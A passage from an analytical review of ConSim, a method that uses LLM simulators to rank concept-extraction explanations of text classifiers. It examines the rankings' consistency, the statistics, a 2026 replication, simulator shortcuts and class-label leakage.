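| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Tweets | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

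The no-explanation baseline changes rank the most. It ranks last on biographies, where even PCA and SVD concepts beat it, but second on IMDB reviews, where only NMF does. NMF can't be used when activations can be negative, so these results don't support using concepts to explain an IMDB classifier with such activations.

Spearman's ρ between the rankings averages about 0.64 across the six pairs of datasets and is lowest, at 0.31, between biographies and IMDB. Most of that disagreement comes from the baseline's rank, and removing the baseline raises that pair's correlation to about 0.75. So ConSim's results are more consistent on which extraction method is better than on whether any of them helps.

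### Three simulators

Poché and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used only the biographies and tweets, the two modified models, and the prompts without local explanations. This gave 960 settings with explanations for each Gemini model. They ranked the methods as follows on this smaller set:

| Simulator | NMF | Raw neurons | SAE | ICA | PCA | No explanation | SVD |
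|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

If d is the difference between a method's ranks with two simulators, and n = 7 is the number of candidates, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The GPT-4o mini and Flash rankings differ only in the order of raw neurons and SAE. Each moves by one place, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/336 = 0.96. The GPT-4o mini and Pro rankings differ only in the order of no explanation and SVD, which also gives 0.96. The Flash and Pro rankings differ in the order of both of these pairs, which gives 0.93.

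These correlations are high, but much of the agreement comes from a large gap between two groups of methods. With both Gemini models, the top four methods scored at least 7 points higher than the bottom three, while the gaps within the top four were at most 5 points. If two simulators agreed on these two groups but ordered the methods within each group at random, ρ would still average 0.75.

Raw neurons also rank above SAE with two of the three simulators, which reverses their order in the main experiment. It is unclear which two, because SAE ranks higher with Flash in the summary table but with Pro in the charts of win rates. If the charts are right, GPT-4o mini and Flash agree perfectly and the other two correlations are both 0.93, so the conclusion is much the same. Poché and colleagues also write that PCA and SVD fall below both baselines, but PCA ranks above the no-explanation baseline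 with all three simulators.

The smaller experiment leaves out the IMDB film reviews, where concepts did worst compared with no explanation. We therefore can't tell from the high agreement on biographies and tweets whether the simulators would also agree that explanations of an IMDB classifier are mostly unhelpful.

### Word lists beat labels

Describing concepts with their five most activating words worked better than using labels written by o1. Poché and colleagues compared the two using NMF, SAE and ICA concepts. The word lists did better on all four datasets, with all three simulators, and on every one of the five explained models except the ordinary T5. About half of the differences between datasets and models were statistically significant.

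On IMDB, the o1 labels ranked lower than giving no explanation. Poché and colleagues write that this happened on half of the datasets, but their table shows it on only one of the four.

The choice of description also affects the ranking of extraction methods. With word lists, NMF comes first, followed by ICA, SAE and raw neurons. With o1 labels, NMF, SAE and raw neurons tie for first and ICA is fourth. Poché and colleagues consider the order preserved, and NMF does stay at the top and the bottom three keep their places. But the differences between the better extraction methods largely disappear when every direction gets a label from the same fixed list.

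### A trade-off between faithfulness and complexity?

Poché and colleagues also checked whether simulatability ranks the extraction methods in the same order as eleven existing metrics:

| Metric | Kind | Correlation with simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| Match between original and reconstructed outputs (KL divergence) | Faithfulness | 0.46 |
| Match between original and reconstructed outputs (squared error) | Faithfulness | 0.42 |
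| Match between original and reconstructed activations | Faithfulness | 0.39 |
| Completeness, or how well the concepts alone support the predictions | Faithfulness | 0.28 |
| Covariance between concepts | Complexity | 0.22 |
| Number of concepts shown in the prompt | Complexity | 0.20 |
| Share of concepts shown in the prompt | Complexity | 0.11 |
| Similarity between concept directions | Complexity | 0.07 |
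| Total number of concepts | Complexity | −0.08 |
| Average number of concepts active in a text | Complexity | −0.38 |
| Share of concepts active in a text | Complexity | −0.62 |

Three of the faithfulness metrics measure errors, so a positive correlation would normally mean that worse reconstruction goes with better simulatability. Poché and colleagues instead interpret the results as evidence that greater faithfulness helps. They presumably ranked smaller errors higher, but don't explain the signs.

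ConSim concludes that simulatability seems to measure a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity, but leaves open where it falls between the two. The idea is reasonable. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), which studies vision models, argues that simplifying an explanation to make it interpretable inevitably makes it less faithful.

The evidence for this interpretation is weaker for complexity. Four of the seven complexity metrics have a positive correlation with simulatability, and a fifth is close to zero. Only the two metrics that count active concepts have a clear negative correlation. Both mainly separate methods such as SAE, where few concepts are active, from PCA and SVD, where nearly all are. PCA and SVD may have scored badly for another reason, and with so few extraction methods, we can't tell from a correlation which of their properties was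 responsible.

None of the eleven metrics uses the words in the prompt either. Li and colleagues automatically measure a concept's readability by scoring the coherence of the patterns that most activate it. Comparing their scores with ConSim's would help show whether NMF ranks first because its directions are better or because its word lists are easier to understand.

### The 2026 replication

In September 2026, a team led by Poché that shared members with the original one published a replication with new models to explain and Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, as the simulator. They added news articles and a second emotion dataset, GoEmotions, to the four kinds of text in the original. The biography and GoEmotions classifiers each have 28 classes, so the team tested them on groups of three classes that they often confuse, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. The ten test settings were four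 groups of professions, two groups of emotions and the four other datasets.

They replaced NMF with Semi-NMF, which requires the concept strengths to be non-negative but allows negative numbers in the activations and directions. Unlike NMF, it works on any of the models. They also drew 50 sets of texts for each setting instead of five, and averaged the scores in ten groups of five. Each average covers 100 test texts, so a single prediction changes it by 1 point instead of 5.

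The team first rebuilt the original prompt and tested it on the four kinds of text from ConSim. SAE ranked first, followed by ICA and Semi-NMF, with PCA and SVD at the bottom. They then put each learning example's text, output and explanation together in the prompt, replaced the plus and minus signs with phrases such as "Highly supportive", and asked about one test text at a time. With this prompt and all ten settings, SAE again ranked first, but Semi-NMF moved ahead of ICA. All three still ranked above no explanation, and PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom.

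This is good evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on one simulator or one set of classifiers. It doesn't confirm that NMF is best, because the replication team didn't test ordinary NMF. SAE ranked first in the replication, after tying for second behind NMF in the original paper. Poché and colleagues had warned that their original SAE results were probably too low because their SAE lacked recent improvements, but the replication also used a basic SAE, so better technology doesn't explain the rise.

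Scores from the old and new prompts had a correlation of 0.87. This is limited evidence that the ranking of extraction methods is stable, because the comparison also covers different datasets and prompt types. If some datasets are much easier than others with both prompts, the scores will correlate strongly even if the order of the methods changes. The new prompt usually raised scores. In 60 comparisons, each for one dataset and prompt type, the new prompt scored significantly higher in 26 and the old one in 7, with no significant difference in the other 27.

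The team also tested concept labels that an LLM wrote after the concepts had been extracted, which ConSim had left out. Word lists scored significantly higher than these labels on five of the six types of prompt with concepts, and there was no significant difference on the sixth, although Poché and colleagues had expected the labels to be more interpretable. An LLM-written label may leave out odd words that help explain the model's behavior, such as "delhi" in a concept that counts towards "dentist". People might still find the labels easier to use, especially when they have to remember fifteen of them.

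The replication also found that the test cannot always rank explanations. The team compared ten word attribution methods and found no significant difference between any of the 45 pairs. LIME came first, but its average lead over the others was at most 0.4 points. The 0.17-point difference between two sets of rationales written by different models was not significant either. Even among concept methods, only 6 of 15 pairs differed significantly when the prompts used real class names, and SAE led the others by less than 2 points.

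When the team used Gemma-4-12B or Phi-4 as the simulator instead of Qwen, concepts still generally helped more than attributions or rationales. With Llama-3.1-8B, all the explanations lowered the average score. The team suggests treating this as a failure of Llama, the weakest of the four. That may be right, but excluding simulators that give different results makes agreement among the rest less informative.

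### Thousands of settings, few independent tests

In the original study, Poché and colleagues called a difference significant if a t-test gave p < 0.05, without correcting for the number of tests. Seven candidates make 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, we would expect about one significant difference by chance each time they were compared. Poché and colleagues made many of these seven-way comparisons, for different datasets, models and simulators.

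The replication used the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With the new prompt, 20 differences were significant before the correction and 17 remained significant after it. The lack of a correction in the original was therefore probably not a serious problem for the large differences.

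Dependence between settings is more serious, and the Holm correction doesn't correct for it. For example, NMF's lead over SAE with Gemini 1.5 Flash averages 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 8.8, across 160 settings (2 datasets × 2 explained models × 5 sets of texts × 2 ways of describing concepts × 4 prompt types). If these settings were independent, the standard error would be 8.8/√160 ≈ 0.7, and the lead would be highly significant (p ≈ 0.001).

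But the 160 settings use only 20 different sets of texts. If NMF happens to suit one set, it will tend to do well on that set in all eight combinations of description and prompt. In the worst case, the eight results are identical and the real sample size is 20. The standard error is then 8.8/√20 ≈ 2.0, and a lead of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.26). The true standard error is somewhere between this figure and the one for 160 independent settings. A test that treated each set of texts as one observation would give a safer answer.

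The replication has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its comparison with the new prompt uses 600 matched scores for each pair of methods, but these come from 100 groups of texts, each tested with six prompt types. Four of the ten settings use biographies, so the biography classifier gets 40% of the weight. More texts would make the result more precise for these classifiers, but testing more classifiers is necessary to learn whether the ranking holds for others.

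### Agreement between LLMs and agreement with people

ConSim's consistency counts in its favor because simulators don't always agree. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had LLMs play the customers in tests of AI retail agents, and the agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which LLM played the customer. If ConSim's ranking had changed completely with each simulator, it could not have been a valid measure.

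However, a stable ranking can also be wrong for people. We can write the measured difference between two explanation methods with simulator k as:

Dₖ = H + B + Eₖ

Here H is the difference in how much the methods help people, B is an error that all LLM simulators share, and Eₖ is an error specific to simulator k. Agreement between simulators is evidence that the Eₖ are small, but it can't separate H from B. If NMF and ICA were equally useful to people, H would be zero, but every LLM could still rank NMF higher because of B.

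Abilities and knowledge that LLMs have in common could cause such a shared error. In ALMANACS, for example, GPT-4 didn't need the rationales that helped people predict a model's hiring decisions, and a second LLM with the same knowledge would probably have agreed with GPT-4.

ConSim's three simulators also received the same prompts about the same texts. If NMF's concepts happened to suit those texts, all three would have favoured NMF. Their agreement therefore overstates how consistent the ranking would be, even on a new sample of texts.

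The abstract of *Post-hoc Unsupervised Concept-based Explanation for Language* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which presents the same framework as ConSim, claims that LLMs "effectively simulate human interpretability assessments". In ConSim, Poché and colleagues claim only that LLMs give consistent rankings, and they acknowledge that they have no proof that this holds for people. The experiments support the more cautious claim.

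## Whether LLM simulators use the explanations they are given

The overall ConSim ranking combines prompts that show the real class names with prompts that replace them with neutral labels. When Poché and colleagues analyzed them separately, the benefit of explanations disappeared when the real names were visible. With NMF, SAE and ICA concepts, they could not distinguish the scores of the three prompts with explanations from those of the two baselines. They took this as a sign that GPT-4o mini "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts".

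The two baselines didn't differ either, although one includes 20 learning examples and the other has none. Those examples show what the explained model did, including about ten of its errors, so they contain information about it, but GPT-4o mini got no measurable benefit from them. The gains behind ConSim's ranking must therefore come mostly from the prompts with anonymised classes, which have their own problems.

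### Three kinds of explanation, four simulators

In the 2026 replication, Poché and colleagues tested whether the problem was specific to concepts or to GPT-4o mini. They kept the class names visible and used the top-ranked method of each kind: SAE for concepts, LIME for word attributions, and Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, for rationales. The classifiers being explained can't write text, so none of the rationales comes from the model it explains.

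The concept prompts had the same contents as ConSim's E1, E2 and E3. The attribution and rationale prompts included an explanation for each of the 20 learning examples but no global explanation. Their baseline was the same examples without explanations. The table shows how each kind of explanation changed the average score.

| Simulator | Concepts (three prompts) | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
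| Qwen-3.5-9B | Higher, all three significant | Higher, significant | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Gemma-4-12B | Higher, significant for E1 and E3 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Phi-4 | Higher, all three significant | Higher, not significant | Higher, not significant |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lower, significant for E2 and E3 | Lower, significant | Lower, significant |

With Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, the average score for each type of prompt was between about 0.64 and 0.68. Including concepts generally led to one to three more correct predictions per hundred texts. Gains this small can be statistically significant because each comparison uses 100 matched pairs of scores, but they varied considerably between datasets.

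The choice of method within each kind also mattered little in the replication's rankings. SAE led the other concept methods by only 0.013 to 0.018, and the attribution methods did not differ significantly from one another.

The small gains from concept explanations seem to be real. Poché and colleagues also tested an explanation whose only concepts are the class names, such as "surgeon" for the class "surgeon". The names were already visible, so this explanation added text but no information, and it changed Qwen's average score by only 0.002. Extra text therefore doesn't raise the score by itself, just as the control heatmaps did not help people in Colin's experiment.

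### High scores with nothing to go on

The simplest baseline, NE1, gives the simulator the class names and a description of the task, but nothing about the explained model. Scores still exceeded 0.7 on several datasets.

The explained model gets half of the test texts wrong, so a simulator that scores 0.7 must match at least 40% of those errors, as shown earlier. If it matches only 90% of the model's correct outputs, it must match half of the errors.

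A simulator that always gave the gold label would score 0.5, so knowing the gold labels can't explain this result. The simulators must have been making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. For example, if a surgeon's biography mentions only a clinic and the insurance plans it accepts, both models might reasonably answer "physician". Some gold labels may also be wrong. The shortcut is therefore to give whatever answer seems best to the simulator, whether or not it matches the gold label, and this is often the classifier's answer too.

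On the IMDB film reviews, the simulators and the classifier made different mistakes. All four simulators matched the gold label more than 90% of the time with NE1 and with E1, which adds a global explanation. They matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, whichever prompt they received.

We can work out from these figures how many of the classifier's errors the simulators anticipated. Let c be the share of correct outputs that a simulator matches, and e the share of errors. With two classes, a simulator that doesn't match an error must have given the gold label, so:

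agreement with the classifier = ½c + ½e

agreement with the gold label = ½c + ½(1 − e)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

e = agreement with the classifier − agreement with the gold label + ½

The simulators' answers matched the classifier's predictions at a rate of at most 0.53 and the gold labels at a rate of at least 0.90, so e is at most 0.13. This means that even with the global explanation in the prompt, the simulators anticipated no more than about one in eight of the classifier's errors. Tossing a coin for each review would have matched the classifier about as often overall and anticipated half of its errors.

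A dataset's scores depend heavily on how similar the simulator's errors on the texts are to those of the explained model. This similarity is unrelated to the explanations. Subtracting the baseline removes its effect, but the remaining difference is small.

### Different predictions, similar scores

Poché and colleagues also compared a simulator's individual predictions across different prompts. On average, any two types of prompt led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of the texts. The prompts included NE1, so most predictions stayed the same whether the simulator had learning examples, explanations or neither.

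However, 10% to 23% of the predictions did change, far more than the scores did. For example, if an explanation changes 16 of 100 predictions in a two-class test and raises the score from 65 to 67, then 9 predictions went from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. A simulator that completely ignored the explanation would have changed no predictions.

Some of these changes are random, because repeated runs of the baseline prompt did not always give the same predictions. To measure the explanations' effect, we would need to know how often two runs of one prompt agree. If they agree 99% of the time, most of the changes are responses to the prompt, but if they agree only 85% of the time, the explanations may have had almost no effect.

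Changing the simulator made about as much difference as changing the prompt. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 agreed with one another on about 85% of their predictions, as expected of simulators with similar prior knowledge.

### Two accounts of a dentist

The explanations didn't all score alike because they had similar contents. For the classifier's choice between dentist, physician and surgeon, the leading concepts from SVD and SAE had little in common:

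| Class | Leading SVD concept | Leading SAE concept |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist | Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty (counts against) | D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified (counts in favour) |
| Physician | Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty (counts in favour) | Hematology/Oncology, hospital/clinic, preventative (counts in favour) |
| Surgeon | None shown | Medical-surgical, hospital/clinic, therapeutic (counts in favour) |

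Both methods averaged 0.712 on these biographies across the three concept prompts. Poché and colleagues present this as evidence for the shortcut, because a reader who relied on the explanations should have scored higher with one method than with the other.

The SAE concept makes more sense, but it is not necessarily more informative, because any LLM already knows that dentists work on teeth. The SVD concept contains something less obvious, that academic language moves the classifier away from "dentist" and towards "physician". A simulator that used this would predict "physician" for a dentist who teaches at a university, and might correctly predict some classifier errors that it would miss using common sense alone.

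Equal averages could therefore mean that the simulator ignored both explanations, that neither contained much new information, or that each helped with different biographies. Testing only dentists' biographies with academic vocabulary would tell us more. If the simulator predicted "physician" more often for these biographies when given the SVD explanation, it must have used that explanation.

### Asking the simulator to imitate the classifier

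The prompts so far asked the LLM to classify texts, so it may have given its own answer because nobody had told it to predict another model's. Poché and colleagues tested this by telling the LLM that it was simulating a text classifier and should reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree". They also renamed the "Label" field to "Model's prediction" and changed nothing else.

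The new instruction generally lowered Qwen's scores, so misunderstanding the task can't be the main reason for the small gains. Poché and colleagues compare the behaviour to goal neglect, a term in psychology for understanding an instruction but failing to act on it.

Qwen may instead have acted on the instruction but been unable to identify when to disagree. If it would normally match 66% of the outputs in a two-class test, reversing 10% of its answers at random would lower its expected score to 0.9 × 66% + 0.1 × 34%, or about 63%. Telling a simulator that the classifier makes mistakes doesn't help unless the simulator can identify where they occur.

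A more detailed instruction might work better. In a related test in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) warn the simulator that the explained model makes mistakes and that predicting the correct answer will not work. They also have it reason in writing before answering, whereas the simulators in the replication answered without reasoning.

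### Harder labels

Explanations helped most clearly on GoEmotions, where the classes in each group are easily confused (anger, annoyance and neutral in one group; admiration, approval and caring in the other). The classifier being explained has an F1 score of only 0.541 on the full dataset. The simulators' baseline scores were also lower on GoEmotions, so there was more room to improve.

Poché and colleagues see this as support for the shortcut hypothesis. In their view, an explanation matters more when a simulator can't easily answer from prior knowledge, so they recommend testing explanations on new or difficult tasks.

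But a simulator can also improve on such a task by learning how the dataset is labelled rather than how the model behaves. People disagree about where annoyance ends and anger begins, and a list of words for each class may show the simulator where the boundary lies in this dataset. That would help it predict any classifier trained on the same data. To show that the explanation describes this particular classifier, an evaluation would have to find that it helps the simulator more than an explanation of another classifier trained on that data.

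### Uninformative or unused?

The small gains may mean that the explanations contain little the simulator doesn't already know, or that they contain useful information it doesn't use. Poché and colleagues consider a fault in the test more plausible than three separate failures of explanation methods, because the same pattern appeared with three kinds of explanation and three simulators. But they also say that their results "do not establish that explanations are unused".

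The consistency is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the explanations describe the same few classifiers and every test covers those classifiers' errors. If the errors come from rare details of individual texts, a short list of important concepts, a few highlighted words and a small model's rationale could all fail for the same reason. ConSim's prompts also leave out low-importance concepts, which may be the ones that cause unusual errors.

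In ConSim, the learning examples did not help, which is better evidence that simulators leave some information unused. But even a careful reader might learn little from ten errors, especially if each has a different cause. Llama's results count against the idea that simulators ignore the explanations, because its scores fell when it received them.

A positive control could separate the two readings. Researchers could train a biography classifier to answer "dentist" whenever a text mentions Delhi, then give the simulator an explanation that includes this rule. If the score on biographies mentioning Delhi didn't rise, the simulator would be failing to use information the explanation contained. Mills and colleagues did something similar in ALMANACS when they replaced the explained model with a formula, and GPT-4 did use their explanations of the formula.

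Poché and colleagues could also have used ConSim's upper-limit prompt, which gives local explanations for the test texts themselves, but the replication leaves it out. These explanations nearly reveal the outputs, so a simulator that still gave its own answer would clearly be ignoring them.

People bring prior knowledge to the test too. Anyone who reads about root canals will answer "dentist", and Celar and Byrne's participants predicted an app's decisions better for alcohol than for unfamiliar chemicals. Hase and Bansal's students, an even closer comparison, correctly predicted 63% of a film review classifier's outputs without explanations, on a test that also balanced correct outputs and errors, and every explanation changed this by less than 4 points. The LLM simulators' results are similar, with scores of 0.64 to 0.68 and gains of one to three points.

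If explanations of text classifiers help people this little, an LLM that shows almost no gain may be giving the right result. But the human study's margins of error on the reviews were 9 to 13 points, so it could have missed gains several times larger than the LLMs'. Finding out whether LLMs rely on prior knowledge more than people do requires giving both the same test, as Hong and Roth did in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

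### Stronger simulators

The simulators in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and ran without reasoning. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger simulators, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on a form of counterfactual simulation.

The explained models were language models responding to ordinary prompts. The predictor receives the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after the parameters were renamed a and b.

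The predictor could also inspect the explained model's activations. In the condition closest to ConSim, it chose words in the conversation and received the 15 most active SAE concepts for each word, with written descriptions. Two other tools were activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in free text.

Karvonen and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

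| Predictor | Conversation only | With SAE concepts | With activation oracle | With language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. More tool calls and more words per call did not help Opus either. Karvonen and colleagues had another strong model, Claude Fable 5, try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

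Here the explanations did influence Opus, reversing 8% to 16% of its yes-or-no answers, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. About two-thirds or more of these reversals were towards "this edit will have no effect", which random variation wouldn't easily produce. With the language autoencoder, for instance, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

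In one case, Gemma had to call a software tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever mentioned the connection between them. When the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims. This is evidence that the explanations were uninformative, at least for these tools.

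The result doesn't transfer directly to ConSim. The SAE tool listed which concepts were active but not how they affected the output. ConSim's plus and minus signs show which class each concept supports, which is the kind of connection Karvonen and colleagues found missing. Testing ConSim's full explanations with simulators this strong would show whether adding this connection is enough.

### Explanations that do help

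LLM simulators can gain much more from other explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 language models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five LLMs, four of them among the 18, then predicted each model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features. They always saw the original answer, but only sometimes saw the explanation.

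The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the explained model. Mayne and colleagues also calculate the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This was 11% to 37%. In the replication, concepts raised the score by one to three points from a baseline of about 0.65, which is only 3% to 9% by the same measure.

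Several differences between the tests could account for this. Mayne's predictors predicted the outcome of a case very close to the explained one, while ConSim's simulators applied explanations of 20 texts to 20 unrelated ones. It is also harder to use prior knowledge to work out whether a particular language model will predict that a patient has heart disease.

However, the gains don't show that the predictors learned much about the individual model. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same original answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so roughly nine-tenths of it remained. Much of the benefit probably came from reading a sensible argument for the answer, which any capable model could have written. The explanations also reduced the predictors' tendency to expect, wrongly, that a small change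 in the case would alter the answer.

Stronger predictors gained less. The last column applies the formula to the average accuracies:

| Predictor | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

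The two strongest predictors had less room to improve and achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement. Replacing Qwen-3.5-9B with a more capable simulator could therefore reduce ConSim's gains, because the simulator would predict more outputs without help. Reasoning might instead increase the gains by letting the simulator compare the learning examples and look for patterns in the errors.

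A bad explanation can also harm a strong simulator's predictions more than a weak one's. Karvonen and colleagues trained two language models to explain their own unexpected behaviour and gave the explanations to five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The explanations improved the weakest simulators' predictions but worsened those of the strongest, which had been predicting well without them. The explanations were specific and confidently worded but often wrong. Whether a test rated them helpful or harmful would therefore depend on which LLM was the simulator.

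## What happens when class names are hidden from the simulator

Poché and colleagues included anonymised prompts in ConSim's design to prevent the task-solving shortcut. When "Class_0" replaces "surgeon", a simulator can't work out the right label just from a biography's mention of operations.

When class names were hidden, explanations clearly raised GPT-4o mini's scores, and some extraction methods did significantly better than the baselines. NMF's average gain over no explanation was 7.6 points across all prompts, so if the gain was roughly zero on the half with real names, it must have averaged about 15 points on the anonymised half.

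### A key to the labels

Predicting a hidden label requires working out both what the label means and what the model will answer. An explanation can provide the label's meaning without indicating what the model will answer. In the 2026 replication, Poché and colleagues tested this with a baseline they call classes-as-concepts, an explanation whose only concepts are the class names.

Suppose a classifier chooses between surgeon, physician and dentist, and the prompt calls them Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2. The explanation is "Class_0: surgeon, Class_1: physician, Class_2: dentist". The classifier gets 10 of 20 test biographies wrong. Without the explanation or any learning examples, the simulator can only guess, and it matches about 7 of the 20 outputs. With the explanation, it can identify someone who operates on knees as a surgeon and answer "Class_0". If it gives the gold label every time,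 it matches 10 outputs, and its score rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

This explanation gives the simulator no information about the classifier's errors. Anyone with the list of classes could have written it without running the classifier.

Learning examples also help the simulator decode the labels, but not reliably. In ConSim's biography task, 20 examples cover ten professions, and about half of the outputs are wrong. The simulator might see "Class_0" once for a surgeon and once for a dentist, so an explanation that names the class is very useful.

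The replication compared classes-as-concepts with six other sets of concepts and no explanation, using Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator:

| Result | Visible names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| First place | SAE | Classes-as-concepts |
| Difference between classes-as-concepts and no explanation | 0.002 (not significant) | 0.138 |
| Pairs of methods that differ significantly | 10 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

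With hidden names, classes-as-concepts scored significantly higher than every other candidate, and 0.138 higher than no explanation. SAE came closest, 0.022 behind, so it gained 0.116 over no explanation. With visible names, no two methods differed by more than about 0.02, so more than four-fifths of SAE's overall advantage over no explanation came from the prompts with hidden names.

### What this means for the original ranking

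ConSim had no classes-as-concepts baseline, so we don't know how NMF would have compared with one. But the published NMF prompt contains much the same information as that baseline would, since its word lists name nine of the ten professions. Even when class names are hidden, a line like "Class_0: surgeon, neurosurgery, surgery, surgeons, surgical" effectively labels the class.

SVD concepts can be much harder to match to a class. In the replication's comparison of dentists, physicians and surgeons, SVD's academic words don't show which class they describe, while SAE's "D.D.S." and "teeth" do. The two methods scored equally on this comparison when class names were visible, but with hidden names SAE could score higher just because its words identify the classes.

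The differences between ConSim's datasets fit this account. Decoding the labels helps more when there are more classes, because guessing works less well. The table compares the expected score from guessing with the score from always giving the gold label. It also lists the rank of the no-explanation baseline in the main experiment.

| Dataset | Classes | Guessing | Always the gold label | Possible gain from decoding | Rank of no explanation (of 7) |
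|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 3 |
| Tweets | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Biographies | 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7 |

The no-explanation baseline ranks worse on datasets where a simulator can gain more from decoding. Four datasets are too few to prove this, and explanations may also have more room to convey useful information about the model when there are more classes. Still, decoding would explain why concepts seemed so helpful on biographies and mostly unhelpful on IMDB.

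Decoding the hidden class names from the concept words would also explain some of the agreement between GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini models. Poché and colleagues compared them only on biographies and tweets, where decoding matters most. Any capable LLM can infer that "attorneys, lawyer, counsel" means attorney, so methods whose words reveal the classes would score well with all three.

Label leakage may not be the only reason NMF won. Its concepts may also contain real information about the model, such as the link between Indian place names and dentists, and the score doesn't separate the two. A simple check would be to give an LLM each method's anonymised explanation without any texts and ask it to match the labels to the real class names. If the methods that did best at this matching also ranked highest in ConSim, leakage would be the likely reason.

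### Isn't knowing the classes part of understanding the model?

One could reply that an explanation is useful if it tells people what Class_0 means, because they don't understand the classifier without knowing that. This is true of some models. For example, if a system sorted customers into unnamed, numbered groups, much of what users wanted to know would be what each group represented.

The classes in ConSim's classifiers have names that users know. The experimenters hid these names from the simulator, so an explanation that reveals them only restores the hidden information. Even where users don't know the names, a list of them would be easier to produce and clearer than any set of extracted concepts.

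The reply does even less to defend a ranking of methods. Classes-as-concepts would give the same explanation for an accurate biography classifier, a poor one, and one that answers "dentist" whenever a text mentions Delhi. We therefore can't use a ranking that puts it first to decide which method best describes a particular model.

### Removing the words that leak

Poché and colleagues point out that even if the class names were masked in the explanations too, synonyms and related words would still reveal the classes. For example, if we remove "dentist", "dentistry" and "dental" from the NMF concept, "tooth" and "teeth" remain.

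Researchers have had a similar problem with concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that score a set of readable concepts and then choose a class from those scores. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a filter that deletes concepts too similar to a class, to avoid explanations like "this is a cat because it is a cat". The filter in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) deletes any concept that contains a class name, so it would delete "dentist" but not "teeth".

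*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) goes further and has GPT-4o mini list synonyms, related species and broader categories to filter out. Its example list for the tench, a kind of fish, is "fish, animal, cyprinid, carp, vertebrate". An equally broad filter for dentists might remove "teeth", "clinic" and "medicine", leaving very little to explain the classifier with.

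Filtering is also more harmful in ConSim than in concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model never uses the concepts that its designers remove before training. ConSim explains a model that is already trained, so if a direction responds to the word "dentist", removing that word makes the explanation less accurate.

Masking a word can still leave clues about it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a blank before a verb whose form suggests that the missing word is a negation. Its pilot experiments showed that models can exploit such clues. In a list of concepts, the blanks could show which concepts contained a class name.

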